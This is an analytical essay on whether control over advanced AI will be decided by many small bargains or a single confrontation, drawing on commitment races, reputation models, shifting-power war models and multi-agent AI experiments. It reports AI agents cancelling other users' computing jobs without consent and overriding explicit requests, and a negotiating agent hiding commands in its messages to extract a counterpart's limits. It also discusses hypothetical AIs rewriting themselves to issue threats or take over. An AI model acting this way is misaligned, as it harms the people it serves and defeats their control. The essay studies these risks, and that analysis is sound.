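# Will control over advanced AI be settled by many small bargains?

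## The question and the commitment race worry

Control over advanced AI means the power to decide what the most capable systems do, who may use them and who can shut them down. Companies, governments, courts and customers already bargain over it, and AI systems may one day bargain for themselves. Some writers expect a single confrontation to largely settle who has control. Others expect it to be settled gradually by thousands of contracts, regulations, court rulings and purchases, few of them important alone. How dangerous the bargaining is depends largely on which group is right, because a party facing one enormous bargain has a strong reason to bind itself to an aggressive demand before the other side does, but may have no such reason when it faces thousands of small ones.

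The usual model of that early, aggressive move is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or drive straight on. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. A does best by driving on if B swerves, and by swerving if B drives on, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. The payoffs don't determine who gives way.

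If A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in plain view, A can no longer swerve. B must then choose between −1 and −100, so B swerves, and A wins by having given up an option. But if both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, neither can swerve and both lose 100.

Suppose that two drivers who keep their wheels both swerve, and that a driver who still has a wheel will swerve on seeing the other throw theirs out. Let q be the probability that B has already thrown out the wheel but A has not yet seen it. A's average payoff is (1 − q) − 100q from throwing out the wheel and −q from keeping it, so throwing it out is better only if q is below 1 in 100. Both drivers therefore have a reason to act early, while the other probably still has a wheel.

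In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) found the same logic in ordinary haggling. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than the house is worth, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling then supposed that the two bargain by letter, and that each offer is binding once signed but unknown to the other side until it arrives. Both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, which would make a sale impossible.

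### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) applied this reasoning to advanced AI. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves, since once a threat exists, yielding has better expected consequences than resisting.

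A commitment race arises when every agent adapts to commitments that others have already made. Whoever commits first can steer those who commit later, so each agent wants to commit soon. Each also wants to wait, because an agent that has thought longer about the world and its rivals will choose better commitments. The group would gain from waiting, but each agent gains from moving a little before the others, so they all commit sooner than is wise, while they still know little.

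Who moves "first" here depends on who learns of the other's commitment before choosing, not necessarily on who acts earlier in time. An agent that has already studied a rival's commitment moves second, even if it existed long before the rival, and it can lose because it learned too much.

*The Commitment Races problem* describes one fairly concrete disaster scenario. Two AIs think for a while about game theory, and each then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

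Both standards are respectable, but they can give very different results. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units of computing capacity and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all 100 units, the second can use only 50, and each values every unit it can use equally. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives 50 units to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 units for the first and 33 for the second. If the first has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, their demands total about 117 units, more than the 100 available, and each sincerely regards the other as a bully.

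Kokotajlo answered three objections. The first is that a capable AI would foresee such a bad outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure acts early, on a system that may not yet be wise in the relevant ways. The second is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so there is little reason to expect them among AIs. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code. Others would find that commitment easier to believe, especially when agents bargain by predicting one another's reasoning and bluffing is impossible. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and some may not expect to live among powerful agents who would punish weakness. And people do make brutal threats, especially where no authority stands over them. The third objection is that an agent gullible enough to fall for "commit now,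 before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments for haste and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but would not count on it.

The answer about credibility seems the strongest of these. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and a good deal of human safety may depend on the lack of one. Software could provide it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use" because it lets parties who distrust each other cooperate but also enables extortion and brinkmanship. The answer about reputation is weaker because it depends on which other agents the AIs will deal with, and that is what's in dispute.

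Some obvious fixes don't remove the danger. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group on conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done, as in Schelling's exchange of letters but with software in place of signatures. It may not help to let each demand give way if the other side proves to have made a clashing commitment. A rival who can see that a demand will give way has a strong reason to ask for more, so each AI may prefer to leave its own demand unconditional. The agenda's preferred remedy is to change how the parties bargain so that all of them end up better off whatever strategies they started with. For instance, they could make a breakdown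 less destructive while everyone goes on bargaining as if it were just as destructive as before. The group expects advanced AIs to find such arrangements by default, but worries that an early mistake could rule them out.

A victim can also weaken a commitment by accepting the demand only some of the time, at random. Suppose two parties must split $10 and one of them thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand brings in slightly less than $5 on average and the bully gains nothing by committing earlier. However, this policy makes some deals fail, and it works best when both sides roughly agree on what is fair. In the computing example, the AI that thinks its rival deserves 33 units would reject a sincere demand for 50 about one time in three.

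Kokotajlo labeled the post's claims as weakly held and its conclusion as uncertain, though a note from September 2020 ranks the problem among the most important to think about. *The Commitment Races problem* grants that in most ordinary circumstances the stakes are low enough for reputation effects to dominate. A reputation effect is a change in how later counterparties treat an actor because of what it did earlier. Even an agent that cares only about consequences will refuse to give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if paying would invite more bullying later. The exceptions are cases where the stakes are very high or the reputation effects are weak. Kokotajlo added that first movers can sometimes dominate even in repeated dealings with significant reputation effects, a claim that depends on formal results about repeated games. Still, if the future of AI consists mostly of ordinary circumstances,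 most of the race may never start.

### What the incremental-bargains view claims

The incremental-bargains view is that many small agreements among many actors will settle control over AI. The rival view is that there will be a decisive moment, a single bargain or confrontation whose outcome cannot be reversed and determines most later outcomes. A decisive moment is different from a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. Either can occur without the other. For example, two equally matched states could sign one irreversible treaty on AI, and a company could hold an overwhelming lead for a year without ever using it.

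As an answer to Kokotajlo, the view needs four claims, and each can be true or false on its own.

For many small bargains to settle control over advanced AI, power has to shift slowly, where power means what each side could get by fighting or walking away. If it shifts fast, a side that expects to be far weaker next year has a reason to fight now, because its rival cannot credibly promise to go easy on it later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of how AI might help or hinder cooperation, notes that peace among great powers may depend on avoiding such abrupt shifts.

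The stakes must also be divided, so that even the largest single one is small compared with the whole. Suppose two donors each promise the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other pays too. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. Schelling observed that if they pay in many small installments, neither ever risks more than one. In the same essay, he described how an aggressor can use salami tactics against an opponent who can retaliate only on a grand scale, advancing in steps that are each too small to set off the response. Small stakes limit the damage when both sides commit at once, but they do not remove the advantage of committing first. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the thrown steering wheel to two people who disagree over a restaurant, a new hire or a supplier, and the one who can commit still comes out ahead.

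The number of parties also matters. Reputation restrains a bully only if it must later deal with others who know what happened, and an actor that expects a decisive strategic advantage may expect to need nobody afterward. But having many counterparties can also harden demands, because an actor may want to protect a reputation for never giving in. In one of Schelling's cases, a union that negotiates with many employers can credibly refuse to budge at one plant, since a concession there would weaken its position at all the others. A management with one plant and one union lacks this reason to hold firm.

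Last, future dealings have to stay valuable to the party now deciding. According to Schelling, many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy later opportunities that both sides want more than the immediate gain. Small preparatory bargains help by letting each side show that it understands this. But a company close to bankruptcy has little reason to care what future counterparties think of it, even if there are many of them.

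Some of these conditions can easily hold without the others. Dozens of states might remain after a bargain with an enormous stake. Power might also shift over many years to an actor that eventually needs no one's cooperation, and the future would then lose its value even though the shift was slow.

### Three versions, and three meanings of "gradual"

The view has three main versions. Continuous takeoff is the expectation that AI will improve without sudden jumps, with each system only somewhat better than the last. If so, rivals should stay within reach of the leader, even if progress is very fast.

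Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, pictures advanced AI as a large set of services. In his view, each system does bounded tasks, no single agent pursues long-term goals of its own, and control lies with the many people who build, buy and combine the services.

Under gradual diffusion, the use of AI spreads slowly however capable it becomes, because firms, institutions and households need years or decades to reorganize around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar position, calling AI a "normal technology". In their view, laws and working practices have time to adapt.

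"Gradual" can describe capability, use or control, and these can change at different speeds. A model might suddenly become able to do most of a radiologist's job while hospitals take ten years to buy it, change their procedures and settle who is liable for its errors. Or capability might grow smoothly while control changes hands in an afternoon, for example if a government seized the leading AI company. Developers can also be far apart even when capability grows smoothly. If it doubles steadily every three months, a developer six months behind has a quarter of the leader's capability.

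People can also lose control gradually, without a confrontation, by handing one decision after another to systems they later cannot do without. Writers call this gradual disempowerment. Every step may be a small bargain of the kind the incremental-bargains view predicts, and the result may still be impossible to undo.

The incremental-bargains view is about control, whereas continuous takeoff is about capability, gradual diffusion is about use, and Drexler's view is about how people will build and combine systems. Test scores can therefore rise smoothly, or adoption slowly, without determining who ends up making the decisions. To support a conclusion about control, each of these other three views needs a further argument about stakes, counterparties and the value of the future.

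## Reputation across many dealings: models and experiments

Kokotajlo granted that fear of a bad reputation should ordinarily be enough to stop most bullying. How much this fear deters an aggressor depends on what the aggressor would gain now and lose later.

### A threshold for aggression

Suppose an actor gains G today by making an aggressive commitment and forcing through its demand. From the next period on, each of n later counterparties treats it worse because of what it did, which costs it L per counterparty per period. The actor also discounts the future. A gain of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, a gain of 1 in the period after that is worth δ², and so on, where the discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1. A low δ can mean impatience, or just a good chance that the dealings will soon end. Valued today, the whole future loss is

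nL(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δnL/(1 − δ),

and the aggressive commitment pays only if G is larger than that.

Take 20 counterparties, an L of 0.5 and a δ of 0.9. The actor loses 20 × 0.5 = 10 per period, so the threshold is 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90. An actor facing a single stake of 1,000 gains far more than 90, so it commits. Now divide the same 1,000 into 100 stakes of 10. Aggression over any one of them brings in 10 and still costs 90, so the actor holds back. The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions:

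| Case | Threshold | Stake of 10 | Stake of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 90 | Aggression doesn't pay | Aggression pays |
| 250 counterparties instead of 20 | 1,125 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| δ = 0.4, as for a company close to bankruptcy | about 7 | Pays | Pays |
| Each counterparty has only a 10% chance of finding out | 9 | Pays | Pays |
| The winner no longer needs partners (L = 0) | 0 | Pays | Pays |

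In the last row, victory would give the actor a decisive strategic advantage, so the number of counterparties does not matter. An actor that thinks it has an even chance of gaining that advantage already counts only half of the loss, so its threshold is 45.

Dividing the stake also works less well than the example suggests. The small stakes have to come up one after another, with time for news to spread in between. An actor that makes all 100 demands on the same day collects 1,000 before anyone can react and loses only 90. This is a realistic worry for AI because software can negotiate with thousands of counterparties at once. Later counterparties also have to resist. If one stake of 10 comes up each period and every counterparty gives way, the 100 gains are worth about 100 today. That is more than the 90 the actor loses elsewhere, so constant aggression pays even though a single aggressive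 act does not.

An act that nobody hears about doesn't harm the actor's reputation. If each counterparty finds out with probability p, the threshold becomes pδnL/(1 − δ). News that spreads slowly still helps. If every counterparty who hasn't yet heard has a 10% chance of hearing in each period, the threshold falls from 90 to about 47. False accusations also lower the threshold, because an actor that others will blame anyway gains less by behaving well. If counterparties blame a guilty actor 60% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time, the threshold falls from 90 to 27.

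*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) deals with online marketplaces where the sellers are AI agents and the platform sees only noisy and biased complaints. Penalties are also harder to use there, because a language model is sensitive to the wording of its prompt and may not respond to a penalty that would deter a rational seller.

An aggressor would most like its target to see the commitment and nobody else to know about it. A confidentiality clause can come close to achieving this.

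### When counterparties reward toughness

The formula assumes that later counterparties treat an aggressor worse. Some may instead give it what it wants because they are now afraid of it. The standard model of this is the chain-store game, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has a store in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn, in full view of the others, whether to enter the market. If one enters, the chain can accept it and share the market or fight it with ruinously low prices. The payoffs in each town are:

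| | Chain | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, chain accepts | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain would like to frighten competitors away, but this is hard if everyone reasons backward from the end of the game. In town 20 there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain accepts entry and earns 2 instead of fighting for 0. The competitor there knows this and enters. A fight in town 19 therefore cannot influence what happens in town 20, so the chain accepts entry in town 19 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every competitor enters, the chain never fights, and it earns 20 × 2 = 40.

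Selten accepted the logic but did not believe that anyone would act on it. A chain that planned to fight in the first 17 towns would probably scare off most competitors. If all 17 stayed out, it would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. If it had to fight ten of them before the other seven decided to stay out, it would still earn 41. Selten concluded that people do not always follow such reasoning even when they understand it.

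Two papers published side by side in 1982, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, still assume careful reasoning, but competitors in their models cannot quite rule out that they face a "tough" chain that always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early competitors, because doing so helps it pass for a tough one.

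With Selten's payoffs, a competitor gains 1 by entering if the chain accepts it and loses 1 if the chain fights, so it enters only if it thinks the probability of a fight is below 1/2. Only a tough chain fights in the last town, so the last competitor stays out if it puts the probability of toughness above 1/2. In town 19 an ordinary chain sometimes fights too, just often enough that, after a fight, the last competitor puts the probability of toughness at exactly 1/2. If that probability was 10% beforehand, the total probability of a fight in town 19 must be 20%. A fight is therefore twice as likely as toughness, so a 1/4 probability of toughness is enough to keep competitor 19 out. The probability needed halves with each earlier town, reaching about one in a million in town 1.

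If everyone initially believes there is a 1% chance that the chain is tough, and the chain doesn't discount the future, the first 14 competitors stay out. An ordinary chain earns 5 in each of those towns without fighting. Competitors begin to enter only in the last six towns. Having more counterparties makes intimidation easier here, because each one gives the chain another reason to defend its reputation, and everyone knows this.

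In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalized this to any patient player who faces a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen what happened before. Their argument puts a limit on how often the patient player has to prove itself. In the chain-store game, a competitor enters only if it thinks the chain is at most 50% likely to fight. If the chain then fights, by Bayes' rule the probability that it is tough at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six fights bring that probability to at least 64%, and after that nobody enters. Six fights cost a patient chain little compared with its profits from an endless series of later towns, so it earns almost as much as if it had publicly bound itself to fight from the start.

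The same result applies to benevolent commitments. A patient seller can do almost as well as one that has bound itself to deliver good quality. The patient player gets a reputation for whatever policy it would most like others to expect, which is only sometimes an aggressive one.

Competitors in these models learn about the chain only from what it does. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds outside news about the chain's true type in every period. If the chain is only pretending to be tough, the news tends to erode its reputation. Dilmé and Kolb found that the outcome then depends on the cost of a fight. Below a certain cost, the chain can still keep competitors out if the horizon is long enough, even if they start with little suspicion that it is tough. Above that cost, some suspicion of toughness is no longer enough, however patient the chain is. The model approaches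 Selten's original result as the news becomes fully revealing and the 1982 result as it becomes uninformative.

Audits of an AI system or its code could supply such news. They would expose an AI that only pretends to have bound itself to a threat, which should discourage bluffing. But an AI that really had rewritten itself to punish all resistance would benefit from the inspection, because in these models nobody challenges a chain store they know to be tough.

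### When both sides can be stubborn

Each competitor in the chain-store game plays only once, so none has a reason to endure a fight to help later competitors. When two parties both care about the future, each can build a reputation for never giving in. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modeled this in 2000 with two parties who must divide something of value. Each has a small chance of being a stubborn type that insists on a fixed share forever. Ordinary bargainers can pretend to be stubborn, so each side waits for the other to give way while delay reduces the value of a deal.

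Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, each demands 60, and each side's payoff shrinks by 10% per period of delay. A bargainer who gives in gets 40. If it waits one more period, it loses about 4 but gains an extra 20 if the other side gives in meanwhile. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other side has at least about a 20% chance (4/20) of giving in each period. If both sides are equally likely to be stubborn, they give in at that rate, and each ordinary bargainer can expect 40, the same as if it had given in at once. Delay destroys about 20 of the 100 units.

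Now suppose A has a 10% chance of being stubborn and B only a 1% chance. Both are probably bluffing, but A would need to hold out only half as long as B to convince the other side that it is stubborn. In equilibrium, B gives in immediately 90% of the time, and an ordinary A can expect about 58 units, almost what it would get from a proven, unanswered commitment to demand 60. A small initial difference in how stubborn the two sides seem can thus be worth a lot, which gives both a reason to try to seem stubborn early.

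Abreu and Gul also showed that if bargainers can choose among many possible demands, the waste from delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare, and the shares come to depend on who is more patient. But self-modifying software could make stubborn types common. Two AIs that are certain to be stubborn and make incompatible demands will never agree.

### What frightened counterparties do

A reputation for toughness helps an aggressor when frightened counterparties do what it wants, and hurts it when they don't. In the chain-store game, the chain wants competitors to stay away, and fear keeps them away. But fear can also drive away customers, suppliers and investors, and the aggressor then loses business it needs.

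The formula can include both reactions. Suppose that after an aggressive act, each later counterparty that gives way adds 0.5 per period to the aggressor's payoff, and each one that avoids or resists the aggressor subtracts 0.5. If half of them give way, the two effects cancel out and the threshold is zero. If 60% give way, the threshold is −18, so the aggressor would accept an immediate loss of up to 18 to make an example of somebody, even a victim with nothing to give.

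Reputation therefore restrains aggression best when the aggressor needs its counterparties and they can leave easily, hear of abuses quickly and act together. When counterparties meet the aggressor one at a time and have no good way to avoid it, reputation can instead take the place of a commitment device. Schelling's union, which deals with many plants, benefits from a situation like this. One AI company could easily be in both situations, courting large customers who have other suppliers while intimidating small rivals who have few options.

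In a later discussion of commitment races, Kokotajlo argued that a would-be bully must also consider what kinds of agents it will meet. Some may give in to credible threats, but many may have a defense against exploitation, such as a rule or an inherited disposition never to reward a bully. Bullying such agents would at best waste resources. It could also start many nasty fights, and the others might gang up on the bully before it could act. Kokotajlo offered kidnapping as a human parallel. Most people would pay to free a loved one, yet kidnapping for ransom is fairly rare because governments suppress it.

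One critic replied that the bullies can adopt fixed rules too. An agent that expects to lose bargaining power by compromising might bind itself never to accept a "fair" division, and the other side's defenses would then cause a fight instead of preventing one. Kokotajlo agreed that the incentive to commit first applies equally to defensive and exploitative commitments. On balance he expected AIs to handle the problem better than people do, but he still counted it among his top priorities. Another critic pointed out that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content because they need the victims' labor and fear revolt. A superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over, which would make L zero in the formula.

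It seems reasonable to hope that others will gang up on a bully where governments or other institutions already coordinate the response, but less so where they don't. Punishing a bully means giving something up, so each counterparty would prefer to leave it to somebody else.

### Experiments with people

People fight early to build a reputation, at least in simple versions of the chain-store game. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had one monopolist play eight periods against a series of different entrants. "Strong" monopolists did best by fighting in every period, while "weak" ones would have done better in any single period by accepting entry. Weak monopolists still fought all entrants at high rates in the early periods.

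They did so even when the experimenters had included no strong monopolists for them to imitate. Perhaps entrants already suspect that some people enjoy a fight, so the experimenter would not have to create the small doubt that the 1982 models assume. But the players did not behave quite as those models predict, and Jung and colleagues rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's version.

It isn't clear how far the result carries over to real markets. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) objected that the experiment simplified the players' choices so much that it reveals little about markets outside the laboratory. They contrasted it with a classroom experiment from 2000 that used a fuller market, in which incumbents only sometimes ended up with a monopoly. In their view, researchers still lacked a design that reliably produced predatory pricing. A player who can only "fight" or "accept" may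 find it much easier to look tough than a manager who sets prices in several markets at once.

### Experiments with AI agents

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested reputation among AI agents directly. They had six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted to free-ride. They told each model to maximize its own points, and compared several arrangements that should, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. They scored the results on a scale on which 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

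| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One game, no special arrangement | 7% |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record and the records of earlier partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record only | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator to whom players can hand their decision | 70% |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% |

Reputation should have done much better according to the threshold formula. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. A defector therefore gains 1 now but loses at least 1 in each later round once others retaliate. Play continued after each round with probability 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8 × 1/0.2 = 4, well above the gain. Agents saw records of only the last three rounds, but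 even three rounds of retaliation would bring an expected loss of about 1.95, which still exceeds the gain.

The agents readily punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record, so a good record brought little benefit. Reputation also worked better when the game was less likely to continue, although under the formula a shorter future should weaken it.

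Contracts and mediators, which let players make credible commitments, worked best. Players voted on the proposals and no one could impose a contract on the others, so the experiment did not test the unilateral commitments that drive a commitment race.

Selection among models may improve results. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that earn more, the score for repeated play with the same partner rose from 59% to 99%. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because partners change every round. They ran each combination of models only three times, and all six models are now well behind the best ones.

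Results depend heavily on which models are playing. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups made up of a single model played several repeated games. In a "weakest link" game, where the least helpful player typically holds back the whole group, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.00 points, groups of Llama 4 Maverick 2.44 and groups of GPT-5.2 0.62. In a game that needs someone to volunteer for a task that loses them points, Claude Opus 4.6 did worst, averaging −1.39, against −0.73 for GPT-5.2 and −0.38 for Llama 4 Maverick. An AI that learned what to expect from one kind of counterparty could badly misjudge another.

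Negotiation gives agents more room to be aggressive than a choice between cooperating and defecting does. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, for about 120,000 negotiations in all.

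Agents instructed to be "dominant" (assertive and competitive) got better terms in the deals they closed, but the two sides together got less out of those deals. "Warm" agents (friendly and sympathetic) got worse terms per deal, but they closed enough additional deals to earn more points overall in the lease and job negotiations.

The agent that captured the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal what it was prepared to offer, then questioned any offer less generous than that. Its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the lowest 4% of all agents. This hurt its final ranking only because the organizers counted those ratings as part of the score. Another agent, which prepared carefully and protected its own plans, reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value captured and the 97th for how its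 counterparts felt afterward.

These were all single encounters. An agent that bullied its counterparty risked losing that deal, but later counterparties didn't know what it had done. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that warmth might matter more, or differently, if agents remembered one another. In this competition, the scoring rule took the place of reputation by penalizing bad impressions. A market would need some other way to penalize them.

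*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants bought meals and home repairs from AI agents representing businesses. The simulations had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents could search, send messages, make offers and pay, but they could not leave reviews or ratings.

All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, so a quick response was worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. Businesses therefore gained by moving first, even though none had committed itself to anything. When the assistants saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

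This matters for the incremental-bargains view because the parties in a market can restrain one another less than we would expect from their number. When a buyer takes the first offer, the seller has little reason to fear the other 299 businesses. A simple rule, such as requiring assistants to wait for several offers, may fix this, but somebody has to adopt it.

Newer models don't necessarily do well in groups either. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person but shared a limited resource, using 77 scenarios and up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had computing jobs that together exceeded the available budget. A single Opus 5 coordinator serving all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could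 message one another and 7% when they could not.

GPT and Qwen agents canceled or cut back other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model decided what counted as consent, and its judgments were not checked against human ones. In another set of scenarios, where agents arranged shared meals and trips, at least one agent overrode someone's explicit request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model.

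Many agents did nothing, which probably contributed more to the poor results than aggression did. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Runs in which agents interfered with one another's jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference. Adding a team leader helped at every group size, and with instructions to put the most valuable work first, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single coordinator.

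The simplest fix for bad bargaining among many agents was to put one of them in charge, which is awkward for the idea that many small bargains will keep control spread out. But it wasn't the only fix. In the scenarios with shared orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that no agent could check out before it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 45% when the episodes were simply tried again. Reserving checkout for a leader made almost no difference.

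No experiment has measured how hard an agent can push before others turn against it. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) comes closer than most, because it places an agent in repeated bargaining, trading and persuasion games with a changing population of agents and people. It notes that standard theory does not explain how such a mixed population reacts to repeated pressure, or how fast the reaction changes. It measures how often others cooperate but does not estimate the point at which they stop, so we still have no good estimate of L for a population like the one advanced AIs would face.

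### What a low-stakes game leaves out

Better experiments of this kind could supply that figure, and could also show how quickly bad news spreads and how many counterparties give way. They would still leave out the situation that matters most in a commitment race, in which one agent could win so much that it stops needing the others. The agents in these games play only for points, meals, repairs or computing time. They also normally have no future to protect, because each run starts afresh. An agent that behaves aggressively in these games may therefore become more careful when its reputation lasts, and one that behaves well may do so only because it has too little to gain from aggression.

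Researchers could build part of the missing case into a game. Agents might trade peacefully for many rounds and then, without warning, get one chance to seize enough that they would never need their partners again. Researchers could run the game with and without a way for agents to bind themselves in advance. But the prize would exist only inside the game, and a capable model might not treat it as real.

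The same difficulty applies to the records that AI companies, governments and AI systems build in real dealings. In the example at the start, an actor with a threshold of 90 keeps its word over every stake of 10, whether it is honest or merely calculating. Other parties would learn little from thousands of such deals about which kind of actor they would face over a stake of 1,000.

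## Bargaining while power is shifting: formal models

The reputation threshold assumes that an actor will stay about as strong as it is now. But for a company, state or AI system that expects to fall behind, waiting reduces what it could get by fighting or walking away. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly as a cause of war, but "fighting" in their models can stand for any costly way of forcing an outcome, including a lawsuit or a coup.

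### Why a weakening side may fight

Suppose two sides divide a flow of benefits worth 1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole flow is worth 10 today. If the declining side fights now, it wins the whole flow with probability 0.6 and loses 1 whatever the outcome, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it. The rising side wins with probability 0.4, so it can expect at most 4. Both would do better with a deal that gave the declining side 0.55 each period, which would be worth 5.5 to the declining side and 4.5 to the rising side.

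Now suppose both sides know that the declining side's chance of winning will drop to 0.4 next period and stay there. Fighting will then be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to it. If the rising side makes all the offers, it will offer a future worth exactly 3, and the declining side will accept because it has no better option. The rising side would break a promise of 0.55 forever as soon as the odds had shifted, so the declining side can't rely on one. The declining side therefore needs 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.3 now to give up a fight worth 5, but only 1 is available, so it fights.

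If the declining side's chance of winning drops by only 0.02 per period for ten periods, fighting will still be worth 4.8 to it next period. It needs 5 − 0.9 × 4.8 = 0.68 now to accept peace, which the rising side can give. The amount needed falls to 0.50 by the last drop, and the same total decline passes without a fight. The largest single drop the rising side could compensate for at the start is a little under 0.06.

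More frequent bargaining doesn't help if the shift takes the same amount of time. If the period of the 0.2 drop is split into ten short ones, the odds move by only 0.02 in each. But the declining side then needs about 0.25 in the first short period, when only about 0.10 of benefits arrives.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, turned this logic into a general condition. Let B be the value of the whole flow, and let R and D be what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting. The rising side can never credibly promise to keep less than it could win by fighting later. Peace therefore fails, whatever the bargaining procedure, if

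δR(next period) − R(now) > B − [R(now) + D(now)].

The left side of the condition measures the shift in power, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, if fighting does not reduce the rising side's payoff, the shift is 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 and the surplus is 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, so no procedure can keep the peace. If fighting also reduces the rising side's payoff by 1, the shift is 1.5 and the surplus is 2, so the condition no longer holds. The declining side still fights, but only because the rising side makes all the offers. Giving the declining side a lasting say over later terms, such as a veto the rising side could not revoke, might prevent the fight.

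Powell found the same mechanism in models of different conflicts. In one, a rich elite launches a coup during an economic crisis because the poor majority cannot promise to keep taxes low after it ends. In another, rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak. In a third, a political party that rarely wins office uses its turn in power to protect its policies with inefficient procedures that its opponents cannot easily undo. Powell thought the direct evidence was strongest for the third. American fiscal conservatives, for example, were more likely to propose a line-item veto where they were politically weak and did not expect to keep control of the state legislature.

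The evidence is weaker for war between states. Powell acknowledged that shifts caused by differences in economic growth seem too small to set off wars in this way, though realistic numbers for such simple models are hard to find. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the political science blog Political Violence at a Glance, similarly contrasts gradual economic growth with nuclear armament. Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but the shift was mild and gradual, and the United States never treated either as a security threat. A decision by Iran to build nuclear weapons would change its position radically, even if its economy were shrinking relative to the American one. An AI developer's decision to train or release a much stronger system might resemble the Iranian case more than the German one.

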